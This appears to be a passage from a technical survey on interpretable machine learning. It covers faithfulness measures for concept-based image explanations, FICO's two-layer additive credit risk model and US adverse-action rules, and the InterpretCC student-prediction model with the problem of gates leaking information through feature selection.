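If an explanation describes how a network reaches its output, someone with only the explanation should be able to work out that output. Kumar and Ahuja (2026) base a measure called SURF on this idea in *Measuring the (Un)Faithfulness of Concept-Based Explanations*. They distrust deletion tests because these tests create the unrealistic inputs described earlier, and because filling an area with grey may fail to remove a concept or may disturb others.

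SURF leaves the image alone and builds a surrogate, a simple model that uses only the contents of the explanation. For class i it computes

ŷᵢ = Σₖ αᵢₖ pᵢₖ,

where pᵢₖ is the strength of concept k in the image and αᵢₖ is its stated importance for the class. If three concepts have strengths 2, 1 and 0.5 and importances 1.5, 0.5 and 2, the surrogate's score is 3 + 0.5 + 1 = 4.5. If the network's own score is 6, the error is 1.5. Kumar and Ahuja keep the surrogate this simple because it stands for the reasoning a reader has to do. A complicated surrogate could reproduce the network's output by a calculation no reader would perform.

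They also turn the scores for all classes into probabilities and take half the sum of the absolute differences between the network's probabilities and the surrogate's. If the network gives three classes 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1 and the surrogate gives them 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3, the error is 0.3 out of a maximum of 1.

To check the measure, they built a perfect explanation from the network's own final weights, then replaced the importances with random numbers, and then the concepts too. SURF's probability error rose from 0 to 0.862 and then to 0.883. ICE's own measure gave a perfect result even with random importances, because it ignores them. The measure from another method, ConceptSHAP, rated the completely random explanation better than the perfect one, with an error of 0.125 for the random explanation and 0.865 for the perfect one. ConceptSHAP's surrogate contains a small network with a million parameters,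 which can learn to predict the right classes from meaningless concepts.

Kumar and Ahuja then tested seven methods on a network that recognises 101 kinds of object, with five concepts per class.

| Method | How it finds concepts | Probability error | Same top class as the network |
|---|---|---|---|
| CDISCO | Main directions of variation in the activity | 0.932 | 0.2% |
| ConceptSHAP | Directions chosen to preserve accuracy | 0.882 | 6.3% |
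| CRAFT | Activity of image patches as a sum of a few patterns | 0.878 | 90.6% |
| ICE | Activity of whole images as a sum of a few patterns | 0.628 | 98.9% |
| MCD | Clusters of activity, each described by several directions | 0.426 | 99.4% |
| HU-MCD | The same, starting from image segments | 0.384 | 99.7% |
| Sparse autoencoder | Directions shared by all classes | 0.195 | 99.2% |

CDISCO, ConceptSHAP and CRAFT did about as badly as the random explanation. ICE almost always picked the network's top class but got the probabilities badly wrong. For example, it might give a class 0.35 where the network gave it 0.98.

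The sparse autoencoder did best, but its results also depended on the network. Kumar and Ahuja report in a supplement that it matched the top class of one other network only 62 percent of the time and that of another only 72 percent. Only MCD and HU-MCD improved steadily as the number of concepts grew.

Some of the low marks may overstate the problem. Most of the methods find each class's concepts using only images of that class. To score a photograph of a chair as a possible aeroplane, a surrogate must therefore apply aeroplane concepts to an image they were never meant for, which Kumar and Ahuja give as a cause of the errors. This would matter less to a reader who asks only why the network said "chair". Kumar and Ahuja also took ICE's importances from TCAV, which produces shares of images. Multiplying these shares by concept strengths cannot be expected to give scores on the network's scale.

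The benchmark does not include ACE. SURF works only when a single linear layer separates the concepts from the output, and ACE took its clusters from an earlier layer of Inception-V3. The faults described above give reason to doubt ACE's faithfulness, but SURF has not measured them.

A different kind of guarantee is available for methods that can rebuild the network's activity from the concepts. Kůr, Kukučka and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Framework of Concept-based Explainable AI with Completeness Guarantees*, prove that

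output error ≤ L × reconstruction error,

where L is the most by which the rest of the network can magnify a change in its activity. With a reconstruction error of 0.2 and an L of 3, the rebuilt activity changes the output by at most 0.6 on average (as a root mean square). If everything after the concepts is linear, each concept's contribution can also be added up exactly to give the rebuilt output. These guarantees say nothing about whether people can recognise the concepts.

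### HU-MCD: better segments and an explicit remainder

Grobrügge and colleagues designed HU-MCD to correct ACE's main faults. It divides photographs into segments with the Segment Anything Model, a large pretrained network that outlines objects and their parts. It hides the area around each segment by passing a mask through the network's layers along with the image, rather than by filling that area with grey. The mask removes activity that comes only from the hidden area. In the first layer, it leaves a narrow band around the segment visible, because strict masking there could erase the shape of a small object such as a tyre.

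HU-MCD then describes each cluster by several directions in the network's activity and puts everything the clusters do not cover into a remainder. Because only a linear layer follows, the contributions of the clusters and the remainder add up exactly to the class score. In the paper's illustration, the clusters have a completeness of 0.66, which leaves about a third to the remainder, while ACE does not report how much its clusters leave out.

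In the study with 41 people, participants matched the highlighted region to the right cluster 70 percent of the time with HU-MCD, compared with 43 percent for ACE and 31 percent for MCD, which HU-MCD builds on. HU-MCD also did best when the researchers added or removed segments. It did less well in SURF, where Kumar and Ahuja set the remainder to zero because nobody can interpret it, which left HU-MCD with a probability error of 0.384. With more concepts per class, MCD became more faithful than HU-MCD, though people had found its clusters harder to tell apart.

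### Making discovered concepts part of the computation

A remainder is unnecessary if the network can use only the discovered concepts. Parchami-Araghi, Rao and colleagues (2025), in *FaCT*, place a sparse autoencoder inside an image network, and the later layers receive only what it rebuilds from its concepts. The network belongs to a type called B-cos, whose calculation for any one image reduces to a weighted sum. The score for a class is therefore exactly

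score = Σₖ wₖ(u) · uₖ,

where uₖ is the strength of concept k and wₖ(u) is its weight. In one photograph of a school bus, a "yellow" concept supplied 4.3 percent of the score. Limiting the network to its concepts cost less than three percentage points of accuracy on ImageNet.

Because all classes share the same concepts, the explanation can also help show why the model made a mistake. When the model mistook a basketball game for volleyball, concepts for balls, jerseys and limbs had contributed to the scores for both sports.

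The contributions add up exactly to the score, but the weights depend on all the concepts in the image, so removing a concept that contributes 2 to a score of 10 need not leave 8. When Parchami-Araghi and colleagues deleted concepts in order of contribution, the scores fell faster than under rival measures of importance. They also found a few concepts that contributed to every decision, from which a reader would learn little about any particular image. In their study, 38 volunteers rated the concepts as much easier to interpret than the network's ordinary units.

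*DCBM* (Prasse, Knab et al., 2024) uses a procedure much like ACE's to build a concept bottleneck model. It cuts segments from about 50 images per class, represents them with CLIP and groups them into 2,048 clusters. A new image is scored by its similarity to each cluster centre, and a linear layer predicts the class from these scores. A developer can delete an unwanted concept, such as "stone", before training that layer. However, the scores come from CLIP's representation of the whole image, so a high "wheel" score need not come from a wheel. With so many scores, information about the class can also leak through them, as it did when bird models predicted species from nonsense concepts.

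A model can use the clusters in its computation without anyone knowing what they mean. *Concept Bottleneck Models Without Predefined Concepts* (2024) gives as its main limitation that discovered concepts must be labelled by looking through images, which does not scale to large numbers of concepts. FaCT has 8,192 or 16,384 concepts in each layer it explains. Software can propose names for them, with the errors described earlier, but a person still has to check the names of the concepts that matter.

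## Credit scores built from ten groups of features

Image concepts need so much checking because individual pixels have no meaning. The columns of a credit record already have names and meanings, so a developer can group them before training starts. Lenders have worked this way for decades. FICO, an American credit-scoring company, bases its scores on five categories: payment history (35 percent), amounts owed (30 percent), length of credit history (15 percent), new credit (10 percent) and credit mix (10 percent).

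In 2018 FICO held a public challenge to build an explainable model of loan default. Most entrants trained an opaque model and explained it afterwards. A team that included Rudin instead built a model whose whole calculation can be inspected. Chen, Lin and colleagues (2018) describe this "two-layer additive risk model" in *An Interpretable Model with Globally Consistent Explanations for Credit Risk*. It keeps the traditional grouped design but learns its numbers from data.

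### Sorting 23 features into ten subscales

FICO supplied about 10,000 homeowners' applications for credit secured on their homes. Each had 23 features from credit bureau records, and the model had to predict whether the borrower would fall at least 90 days behind on payments within two years. About half did, because FICO had selected a risky population.

The team read FICO's description of the data and put every feature into one of ten groups, called subscales. Dervovic, Lécué and colleagues (2024) reused the grouping and printed it in full in *Are Logistic Models Really Interpretable?*. A "trade" is a credit account.

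| Subscale | Features |
|---|---|
| External risk estimate | Risk score from an outside source |
| Trade open time | Months since the oldest account opened; months since the newest opened; average months on file |
| Satisfactory trades | Number of satisfactory accounts |
| Trade frequency | Accounts ever 60 days late; accounts ever 90 days late; total accounts; accounts opened in the last year |
| Delinquency | Share of accounts never late; months since the last late payment; worst lateness in the last year; worst lateness ever |
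| Instalment loans | Share of accounts that are instalment loans; balance relative to the original loan; number with a balance |
| Inquiries | Months since the last credit inquiry; inquiries in the last six months, with and without the latest week |
| Revolving balance | Balance relative to the credit limit; number of revolving accounts with a balance |
| Utilisation | Number of bank accounts with high utilisation |
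| Trades with a balance | Share of accounts with a balance |

The grouping took only 23 decisions, but the subscale names do not always describe their contents well. "Trade frequency" includes two counts of seriously late accounts, so an applicant whose risk rose on that subscale might have missed payments, although the name suggests only that they open accounts often. Four of the subscales contain a single feature, so grouping does not simplify them.

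### From a feature to a risk estimate

The first layer turns each feature into points by means of step functions, which stay flat and then jump at set thresholds. The external risk estimate has thresholds at 64, 71, 76 and 81, and a higher value means a safer borrower. An applicant gets 0.782 points for being below 64, 0.748 for being below 71, 0.595 for being below 76 and 0.768 for being below 81. Everyone who has an estimate also gets −1.094. An applicant with an estimate of 33 is below all four thresholds and receives

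0.782 + 0.748 + 0.595 + 0.768 − 1.094 = 1.799 points.

Software chooses each feature's thresholds separately to best separate borrowers who defaulted from those who repaid. Training then sets the points for each threshold, which cannot be negative, so a lower estimate can never reduce the predicted risk. This rule is called a monotonic constraint, and 16 of the 23 features have one. Without it, the model might assign a higher risk to applicants with a longer credit history, which a lender would struggle to justify to them.

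Each subscale k adds up the points from its own features and converts the total into a probability of default:

r_k = σ(b_k + Σ f_p(x_p)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

Here x_p is the value of feature p, f_p is its step function, and b_k is a constant. In the team's example, an applicant in the lowest band of the external risk estimate gets 1.799 points and has a subscale risk of 81.9 percent, which implies a constant of about −0.29. The approximate risks in the other rows are calculated from this constant.

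| External risk estimate | Points | Subscale's risk of default |
|---|---|---|
| 0–63 | 1.799 | 81.9% |
| 64–70 | 1.017 | about 67% |
| 71–75 | 0.269 | about 50% |
| 76–80 | −0.326 | about 35% |
| 81 or more | −1.094 | about 20% |
| Missing: no bureau record or no investigation | 1.094 | about 69% |

Developers train each subscale separately, using only the borrowers' repayment outcomes as labels. The 81.9 percent is therefore the risk a lender would estimate from the external score alone. Developers can then adjust both layers together, but the subscale risks might no longer have exactly this meaning, just as concept scores matched their labels less closely in jointly trained bottleneck models. On the FICO data, the two ways of training gave almost identical results.

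### Combining the subscales for one applicant

The second layer multiplies each subscale's risk by a weight, adds the results and converts the sum into the final probability:

r = σ(b + Σ α_k r_k), with every weight α_k ≥ 0.

In *A Holistic Approach to Interpretability in Financial Lending* (Chen, Lin and colleagues, 2021), the model predicts a 95.2 percent risk of default for a sample applicant called Demo 1. That probability corresponds to a sum of 2.99 across the ten subscales and the constant b. Delinquency contributes 1.973 and trade open time 1.947, a total of 3.92, so the other eight subscales and b must together contribute −0.93.

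If the delinquency contribution fell to zero, the sum would be 1.01 and the risk would drop by 22 percentage points to 73 percent. If the trade open time contribution then fell to zero as well, the risk would drop by another 45 points to 28 percent. The two contributions are nearly equal, but their effects on the risk differ because the final conversion from sum to risk compresses changes near 0 and 100 percent.

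For the two largest subscales, the team's online tool also names the steps that added the most points. Demo 1's list has four entries:

1. The code for the worst lateness in the last year is 6 or less.
2. The share of accounts never late is 95 percent or less.
3. The average time on file is 48 months or less.
4. The average time on file is 69 months or less.

The last two entries concern the same feature, so the list gives three distinct reasons.

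The ranking measures each subscale's contribution from a risk of zero rather than from the risk of a typical applicant, a weakness that the papers do not discuss. Suppose one subscale has a weight of 4 and gives an applicant a risk of 0.5, which is ordinary in this population, while another has a weight of 2 and gives the same applicant a risk of 0.9. The first contributes 2.0 and the second 1.8, so the first would rank higher even though the second risk is more alarming. Subtracting the average applicant's contribution from each would avoid this.

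### Accuracy against unrestricted models

Chen and colleagues compared the model with standard methods ten times, each time training on nine tenths of the data and testing on the rest. AUC is the chance that a model ranks a random defaulter as riskier than a random borrower who repaid. XGBoost is a widely used method that adds up the predictions of many small decision trees.

| Model | Accuracy | AUC |
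|---|---|---|
| Two-layer additive risk model | 73.8% | 0.806 |
| The same steps without groups | 73.6% | 0.805 |
| XGBoost, given the steps | 73.2% | 0.800 |
| Two-layer neural network, given the steps | 73.1% | 0.800 |
| XGBoost, given the original features | 70.9% | 0.782 |
| Two-layer neural network, given the original features | 68.4% | 0.750 |

The top four methods are about equally accurate, since the accuracy of each varied by about two percentage points between test rounds. The groups and constraints therefore did not measurably reduce accuracy here. They did not improve it much either, since the other methods were nearly as accurate when they used the same steps. The 2018 paper suggests a likely reason, which is that the 23 features already summarise a credit history well, and most methods perform alike on such data.

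Grouping lowered AUC slightly more when Dervovic and colleagues tested the design on 24 sets of lending and bankruptcy data. The grouped version's AUC was typically about 0.008 lower than the ungrouped version's and 0.017 lower than XGBoost's. Those averages depend heavily on two sources, since 13 of the sets are subsets of one lender's records and five cover Polish companies. On one Polish set, the grouped model scored 0.881 and XGBoost scored 0.927.

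### Why this grouping stays faithful

Every feature belongs to exactly one subscale, and the second layer receives only the ten subscale risks, so features cannot affect the prediction in any other way. The model uses the same groups for every applicant, so information cannot leak through the choice of groups, as it can in models that select groups for each input. The ten contributions and the constant reproduce the prediction exactly, whereas group attributions for black-box models have to be computed by a separate method.

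The first layer can also be inspected, unlike the image networks that produce concept scores. A loan officer can trace Demo 1's delinquency contribution to particular thresholds and check them against the credit record. If the record is wrong, the officer can correct the feature and recompute the risk.

Shortening the explanation loses some of this. Naming only Demo 1's top two subscales leaves out the −0.93 from the rest of the model. The team's tool also offers short rules. One is that the model predicts high risk for all 700 past applicants with an external estimate of 63 or less and revolving balances of at least 73 percent of their limit. The model does not use this rule to make its predictions, so late payments might have contributed more than either condition to a particular applicant's predicted risk. Chen and colleagues call these rules "summary-explanations" and warn against presenting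 them as the model's mechanism.

One input, the external risk estimate, is an opaque, consolidated score from another source. A reader can see exactly how the model turned an estimate of 33 into 81.9 percent, but not why the applicant received a 33.

### A risk estimate is not a concept value

A subscale risk is more informative than a bare heading such as "payment history mattered", because it has a direction and a size. But it doesn't record a fact about the applicant. The external risk subscale gives about 67 percent to an applicant with a mediocre estimate of 64 to 70, and about 69 percent to one whose estimate is missing because there is no bureau record or no investigation. A concept such as "has a credit record: no" would distinguish these two applicants.

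People cannot correct a subscale risk the way a radiologist corrects a bone spur score. A loan officer can check whether a payment was late, but cannot observe an applicant's "true" risk of default judged from late payments alone.

The two layers also restrict how features can combine. In the final sum, each subscale's contribution is independent of the others, so the model cannot represent a rule that recent inquiries, which belong to one subscale, matter only when balances, which belong to another, are high. Features within a subscale can interact in a limited way, because the conversion to a probability means that another bad mark adds little once the risk is near 100 percent. The FICO results suggest that the combinations the model cannot represent matter little for those loans. They may matter more for the Polish companies, although the tests did not isolate the cause of the gap there.

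Someone who knows the field must also choose the groups by hand, which Chen and colleagues list as a limitation. For a smaller German dataset of 1,000 loans, they used only two subscales, for credit and personal information, because using more tended to make the model overfit.

### Whether people can use the numbers

FICO ranked the model first in its own evaluation and gave the team an award, but did not publish how it judged the entries. The challenge's organisers held a separate evaluation in which judges used partial explanations, without the interactive tools, to predict model outputs for four applicants. Neither evaluation tested whether loan applicants or officers could understand the model.

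Dervovic and colleagues at the bank JPMorgan tested the more basic assumption that people can reason with the numbers inside a logistic model. Such a model adds up contributions and converts the sum with the function σ, as both layers of the credit model do. In their example, Alice's risk of default is 10 percent and Bob's is 25 percent. Both learn that raising some feature by one unit adds 1.61 to the sum, which multiplies the odds of default (the chance of default divided by the chance of repayment) by five. Alice's risk rises to about 36 percent and Bob's to about 63 percent. Only Bob crosses a 50 percent limit, which few people could see from the number 1.61.

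Their remedy replaces the curve σ with a straight line, cut off at 0 and 1:

risk = 0.5 + sum / 5.2.

One more unit now adds 0.31 to anyone's risk, unless the result reaches the cut-off.

To compare the two versions, the researchers sent a questionnaire to 101 AI specialists at the bank and analysed 36 responses. Participants saw the coefficients of models with two inputs, along with an example input and its output, and predicted how the output would change if one input changed. Each of the six scenarios included a logistic model and its straight-line version, and the researchers did not tell participants what kind of model either was.

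Participants were only slightly better at predicting whether the output would rise or fall with the straight-line version than with the logistic one, by an estimated 3 to 16 percentage points. They were better at predicting the size of the change by 23 to 50 points. When asked about size with the logistic models, participants most often answered "don't know" and least often answered correctly. Even so, most said neither version was easier to use, and only one preferred the logistic model.

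These results show that publishing coefficients is a poor way to explain a logistic model, even to specialists. They are weaker evidence about the credit model, because its tool does the arithmetic and displays the new risk when a user changes a feature. Hiding the type of model probably also hurt the logistic version, since a specialist who knew the formula could have applied it. But the credit model has 23 features and applies the logistic curve twice, so working from its numbers alone would be harder than the participants' task.

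The straight line lowers AUC by only about 0.003, but it turns risks below about 7 percent into 0 percent and risks above about 93 percent into 100 percent. Using it for the final step would change Demo 1's risk of default from 95.2 percent to 100 percent. On one lender's data, about 80 percent of the straight-line additive models' predictions became 0 or 100 percent.

### Whether a category is a lawful reason for refusing credit

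In the United States, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and Regulation B, which implements it, require a lender that refuses a loan to state the specific, principal reasons. The lender need not explain how a factor counted against the applicant, but it must name the factor accurately. Under the regulation's official comments, a lender that considers references only from banks and similar institutions should write "insufficient bank references", not "insufficient credit references". Mondaq's legal article *CFPB Says Creditors Must Provide Reasons for Taking Adverse Action* points out that a lender also cannot merely state that the applicant failed to reach a qualifying score on its own scoring system. A lender therefore could not give Demo 1's 95.2 percent as the reason.

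The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), the federal agency responsible for these rules, applied them to complex models in two circulars. In Circular 2022-03, the CFPB (2022) confirmed that lenders must give applicants specific reasons even when an algorithm makes the decision, and noted that post-hoc explanations only approximate a model. In *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2023-03*, the CFPB (2023) rejected "overly broad or vague reasons" that obscure the real ones.

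Two of its examples concern broad categories. If a lender cuts a customer's credit because of where they shop, giving "purchasing history" as the reason would probably not be enough, and the lender would need to give details such as the type of shop or goods. If an algorithm refuses an applicant because of their profession, "insufficient projected income" would probably not be enough either, even if the lender believes that profession predicts income.

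By this standard, a subscale's name would often be too vague. A lender that wrote "trade frequency" when the points came from accounts 90 days late would hide the fact the applicant most needs to know. The two-layer model also identifies the features, as in Demo 1's list, so the lender can write a better notice. The external risk subscale is harder to explain because the lender may not know what produced the outside score.

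The CFPB withdrew both circulars, along with 65 other guidance documents, on 12 May 2025 in *Interpretive Rules, Policy Statements, and Advisory Opinions; Withdrawal* (2025). The bureau said that it now issues guidance only when it is necessary and reduces the burden on companies, and that the withdrawal was "not necessarily final". Both circulars appear on the bureau's list, *Withdrawn Guidance*. In the notice, the bureau also said that its guidance had often conflicted with the wording of the statutes, but it did not give either circular as an example.

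The circulars imposed no legal requirements of their own, and the notice did not change the Act, Regulation B or the official comments. A lender must still give specific reasons, and the comment about bank references still counts against a heading broader than the factor the lender used. But the CFPB no longer backs the examples about shopping and professions, so lenders and applicants have less guidance when they disagree about how specific a reason must be.

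## Student predictions routed through named feature groups

The credit model adds up all ten subscales for every applicant. InterpretCC, the system for predicting which students will pass an online course, instead selects a few feature groups for each student and predicts from those, which keeps the explanation short. The final version of *Intrinsic User-Centric Interpretability through Global Mixture of Experts* (Swamy, Montariol and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a student for whom the model selected only regularity and video watching, and says that "the model did not use any other aspects to make this prediction". Whether that is true depends on how the model selects the groups.

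### The gate and the experts

Before training, people assign each input feature to one group, whereas some other systems, such as Sum-of-Parts, learn their groups from the data. Every group has its own neural network, called an expert, which receives only that group's features. Another network, the gate, receives all the features and gives each group a weight. With K groups, the model computes

output = Σᵢ G(x)ᵢ · fᵢ(M_G(x)ᵢ), for i = 1 to K,

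where x is the student's record, M_G(x)ᵢ is the part of the record that belongs to group i, fᵢ is that group's expert, and G(x)ᵢ is the group's weight. If the weight is 0, the expert contributes nothing.

Suppose the gate gives regularity a weight of 0.6, assessment 0.3 and video use 0.1. The three experts predict that the student's probability of failing is 0.9, 0.8 and 0.2. The output is 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.80.

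During training, the model uses soft masks, which keep every group's weight above zero so every expert can learn. After training, it uses hard masks, which set any weight below a threshold to zero. In the example, a threshold of 0.2 removes video use, the output becomes 0.78, and the explanation lists regularity and assessment.

Soft masks are useful because training improves a network through small adjustments. If groups were simply on or off, a small adjustment to the gate would usually leave the selection unchanged, so training could not tell whether it helped. The gate therefore turns its score aᵢ for each group into a weight between 0 and 1:

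Gᵢ = exp((aᵢ + gᵢ)/τ) / Σⱼ exp((aⱼ + gⱼ)/τ).

Here gᵢ is random noise that varies which groups the model uses during training, and τ controls how evenly the gate spreads the weight across groups. A low τ gives nearly all the weight to one group.

The weight shows how much a group counted, but not whether it raised or lowered the risk. Each expert is itself a neural network, so a teacher cannot trace its output back to particular measurements, as a loan officer can with the credit model's subscales. Swamy and colleagues claim only that the model is interpretable at the level of groups. They also built a simpler version without groups, called feature gating, which selects single features and passes them to one network.

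### Three ways to group 45 features

The student data are 45 weekly measurements from each of four online courses. InterpretCC uses the first 40 percent of the weeks to predict who will pass. The researchers grouped the measurements in three ways.

The first grouping follows research on learning and has six headings: effort, consistency, regularity, proactivity, control and assessment. The published table lists 15 measures under these headings. For example, total time online is under effort, and how often a student pauses a video is under control.

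The second grouping puts features from the same research paper together. A teacher might then see "Marras et al." in an explanation and learn where some measurements came from, but nothing about the student.

For the third, the researchers told GPT-4 that it was a talented learning scientist and asked it to sort the features into smaller groups of logical concepts. It returned six groups. One, "interaction patterns", received 22 features, more than the other five combined. They include clicks on quiz problems, weekend activity, and how often a student pauses, rewinds or speeds up a video. GPT-4 put other video measurements, such as the share of videos watched or replayed, under "video engagement". An explanation that lists only "interaction patterns" could therefore still depend mainly on how the student watches videos.

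Swamy and colleagues advise grouping features that a teacher would respond to in the same way. By that rule, GPT-4's largest group is too broad, because it includes both low weekend activity and trouble with quiz problems, which call for different help.

The grouping also changes the explanations. On a course in digital signal processing, the model with GPT-4's groups most often selected competency, interaction patterns and assessment. With the groups from learning research, the model gave high weights to effort, proactivity, consistency and control whenever it selected them. Both models were about equally accurate, so we can't use accuracy to decide which explanation of the students is better.

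### Accuracy on the four courses

Most students on these courses fail, so the researchers used balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracies for students who pass and students who fail. Guessing would score 50 percent. The ordinary network in the comparison uses all the features and has no gate.

| Course | Ordinary network | Groups from learning research | Groups by paper | Groups by GPT-4 | Single features |
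|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digital signal processing | 82.8% | 82.3% | 82.4% | 84.9% | 90.8% |
| Geomatics | 73.0% | 81.6% | 69.6% | 81.2% | 71.9% |
| Household water treatment | 73.9% | 72.3% | 78.3% | 75.1% | 82.9% |
| African cities | 74.9% | 72.1% | 69.9% | 71.0% | 77.8% |

On average, GPT-4's groups did one to two points better than the ordinary network, and the groups by paper did about one point worse. The paper's main comparison uses whichever grouping did best on each course, which favours group routing.

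The differences are also uncertain. Each figure is an average of three training runs, and the result for GPT-4's groups on digital signal processing had a standard deviation of 7.6 points. The largest gain was on geomatics, which had 452 students. The researchers kept a tenth of them for testing, so a gain of nine points amounts to about four students.

Group routing also roughly matched ordinary networks at classifying news articles (90.4 percent against 89.9) and film reviews (91.8 against 91.1). On a breast cancer dataset, it reached 94.9 percent against 89.7. These results suggest that routing through groups does not reduce accuracy much, but they are weak evidence that it improves it.

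### Explanations tested on artificial data

To test the explanations, Swamy and colleagues used 5,000 artificial cases with 20 features each. The cases form five clusters, and each case's correct answer depends on a known subset of the features. The researchers compared the five most important features in each explanation with the five that mattered most in the data.

Feature gating found 88 percent of the right features and group routing found 76 percent. Among the post-hoc methods, integrated gradients found 92 percent, LIME 64 percent and SHAP 52 percent. Feature gating was best at ordering the features correctly, scoring 60 percent to group routing's 44 percent. The scores varied so much between runs that most of these differences could be due to chance.

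These tests compare an explanation with the rule that produced the data, but the model may have learned a different rule. The same table has a column for faithfulness to the model, in which both versions of InterpretCC and the two other types of interpretable network in the comparison score "always 100". The researchers based those entries on how they classify the designs, not on an experiment.

### What 56 teachers thought of the explanations

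Swamy and colleagues recruited 56 teachers online and showed them predictions for four students on the digital signal processing course. Each prediction came with explanations from four models: the two versions of InterpretCC, a neural additive model (which adds up the outputs of a small network for each feature), and a self-explaining neural network (which learns its own concepts). The teachers rated each explanation from 1 to 5 on five criteria. They also ranked the criteria by importance, and the weights below come from those rankings.

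| Criterion | Weight | Neural additive model | Self-explaining network | InterpretCC, groups | InterpretCC, single features |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Usefulness | 0.28 | 3.25 | 3.30 | 3.53 | 3.88 |
| Trustworthiness | 0.23 | 3.28 | 3.64 | 3.36 | 3.78 |
| Actionability | 0.21 | 3.08 | 3.25 | 3.37 | 3.77 |
| Completeness | 0.16 | 3.18 | 3.76 | 3.10 | 3.67 |
| Conciseness | 0.12 | 3.13 | 2.82 | 3.72 | 3.68 |
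| Weighted average | | 3.20 | 3.38 | 3.41 | 3.78 |

Group routing scored highest for conciseness, at 3.72, but lowest for completeness, at 3.10. Its overall score was almost the same as the self-explaining network's. According to the paper, teachers preferred InterpretCC on four of the five criteria, but on three of those they preferred single features. They rated single features higher than groups on every criterion except conciseness, where the two were almost equal. The study therefore supports short explanations more than broad categories.

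The explanation teachers saw for one student cited only proactivity. It defined the term, described the two measurements behind it, and graphed the student's proactivity over four weeks next to the averages for students who passed and for those who failed. To make the graph, the researchers put the two measurements on a common scale and averaged them. The model does not compute this average, so the graph adds information that the prediction may not depend on.

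An average can also mislead when high values of two measurements mean opposite things, as they do for working ahead and watching lectures late. Unless someone reverses the second measurement, a student who works ahead and is never late would get a middling score. The description of the graph does not mention such a reversal.

The teachers' opinions are evidence of plausibility. The teachers did not have to predict what the model would do for another student, and the researchers did not tell them whether the model's predictions were right. Swamy and colleagues acknowledge that the wording and graphs may have influenced the ratings, and that general conclusions would need a larger study covering more tasks.

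### How an unlisted group can decide the result

Swamy and colleagues describe InterpretCC's explanations as guaranteed to be faithful. In an earlier draft, they made the stronger claim that the explanations cover everything the model uses. The guarantee holds for the experts but not for the gate, which takes every feature as input. It holds for the experts because an expert with weight 0 cannot affect the output and the other experts never receive its features.

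Suppose a model predicts a student's probability of passing. With the student's regularity and quiz marks held fixed, the regularity expert outputs 0.8 and the assessment expert outputs 0.3. The gate has learned to select the regularity expert for students who watch many videos and the assessment expert for those who watch few.

| Video use | Group selected | Output | Explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
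| High | Regularity | 0.8 | "Only regularity" |
| Low | Assessment | 0.3 | "Only assessment" |

Video use alone determines whether the model predicts a pass or a fail, but it appears in neither explanation. A teacher who reads "only assessment" might help the student with quizzes, although watching more videos would change this prediction.

A removal test would miss the problem if the tester kept the gate's selection fixed, because changing the student's video use would then leave the output at 0.3. If the tester reran the whole model, including the gate, the output could rise to 0.8, and the explanation would then fail the test.

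The gate's weights can also carry information from feature groups it did not select. Suppose the gate selects only regularity for two students, but gives it a weight of 0.9 for one and 0.6 for the other because their video use differs. If the expert outputs 0.8 for both students, the weighted outputs are 0.72 and 0.48. The explanation can show the two weights, but not that video use caused the difference.

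Swamy and colleagues reply that they made the gate a black box on purpose, to keep explanations simple. In their view, users want to know which groups the model used and how much each one counted. They argue that users can't act on the reason the gate selected those groups. They also describe how to build an interpretable gate from decision trees, which could show that the model selected a group because certain features were above certain values. They left it out because it would make the model and its explanations more complicated and might reduce accuracy.

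The reply is reasonable if the gate only selects the group with the clearest evidence. In the example, though, the reason for the selection is the most useful thing a teacher could learn about the prediction. A short explanation could still omit that reason, but it should not claim that the model used nothing else.

### Selections that encode the answer

The gate could also predict the outcome itself and encode that prediction in its choice of expert. Suppose the regularity expert outputs 0.8 for every student and the assessment expert outputs 0.3 for every student. If the gate sends likely passes to the first and likely fails to the second, the model could be accurate. Its explanations would cite regularity for every predicted pass, even though no student's regularity had affected the expert's output.

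Jethani, Sudarshan and colleagues (2021) showed in *Have We Learned to Explain?* that this happens in similar models. They studied systems in which one network, the selector, chooses a few features of each case and a second, the predictor, gives an answer from those features. Developers train the two together to be accurate, usually with a penalty for each feature selected. One such system, L2X, recognised handwritten digits with 96 percent accuracy from a single pixel per image. One pixel reveals very little about a digit, but the selector had already recognised the digit and used the pixel's position as a code to pass the answer to the predictor.

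To detect such codes, Jethani and colleagues trained a separate evaluator, EVAL-X, on randomly chosen sets of pixels. The positions of random pixels carried no code, so the evaluator had to learn to predict from the pixels themselves. Given the pixels L2X had selected, it was 11.4 percent accurate, about the same as guessing among ten digits. On chest x-rays, L2X detected enlarged hearts with 75 percent accuracy, but the evaluator reached 54 percent from the same selections.

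Jethani and colleagues also proved that this kind of training favours selections that encode the answer. If the input fully determines the answer, and there are at least as many features as possible answers, the best solution under the penalty selects at most one feature per case. In a related result for uncertain answers, each combination of selected features can stand for a different probability. Six groups of student features, each either on or off, give 64 combinations, which is in principle enough to encode a fairly precise chance of passing.

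A second proof, which matches the video example, shows that the best solution leaves out features that only determine which other features matter. Jethani and colleagues give the example of troponin, a substance in the blood that indicates heart injury, in patients with chest pain. If troponin is abnormal, doctors should look at images of the heart, and if it is normal, a chest x-ray may be more informative. A selector could choose the right images for each patient and never list troponin, although the troponin result determined the choice.

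*Hide&Seek* (Ellinson, Afshar and Cripps, 2026) measures how often this happens and calls such features switch features. In its example, a café's profit depends on hot drinks in cold weather and iced drinks in warm weather. Many systems replace an unselected feature with zero. If the selector zeroes the temperature only on warm days, the predictor learns that zero means "warm". The system stays accurate, but its explanations for warm days omit temperature.

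In artificial data where a switch feature had two equally likely settings, the theory predicted that a system could omit the switch half the time without losing accuracy. Both systems tested should have listed the switch in every case, but INVASE, which trains a selector and predictor jointly, listed it in about 51 percent of cases and L2X in about 58 percent. INVASE found almost all the other relevant features.

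These systems select single features or pixels, so their results do not show how much InterpretCC leaks. But InterpretCC's gate and experts are also trained together to be accurate with few groups. Swamy and colleagues do not report a test for leakage through the gate. They report that each expert in the breast cancer model was about 12 percentage points more accurate on the patients the gate sent to it than on other patients, and take this as evidence that the experts specialise. The gate could also produce this result by encoding a prediction in its choice of expert. For example, an expert that calls nearly every tumour malignant will be more accurate on the patients sent to it if the gate sends it mostly malignant tumours.

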